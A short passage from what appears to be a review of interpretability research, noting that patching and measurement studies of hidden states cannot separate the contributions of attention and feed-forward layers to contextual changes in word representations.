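None of these experiments shows that attention alone produces the changes. Feed-forward layers may enlarge them, as in the "bank" example. David and Fomin patched whole hidden states, which combine the output of both kinds of layer, and left separating their effects to future work. Hosseini et al. and Hu et al. measured hidden states without intervening on them, so their results can't separate these effects either.
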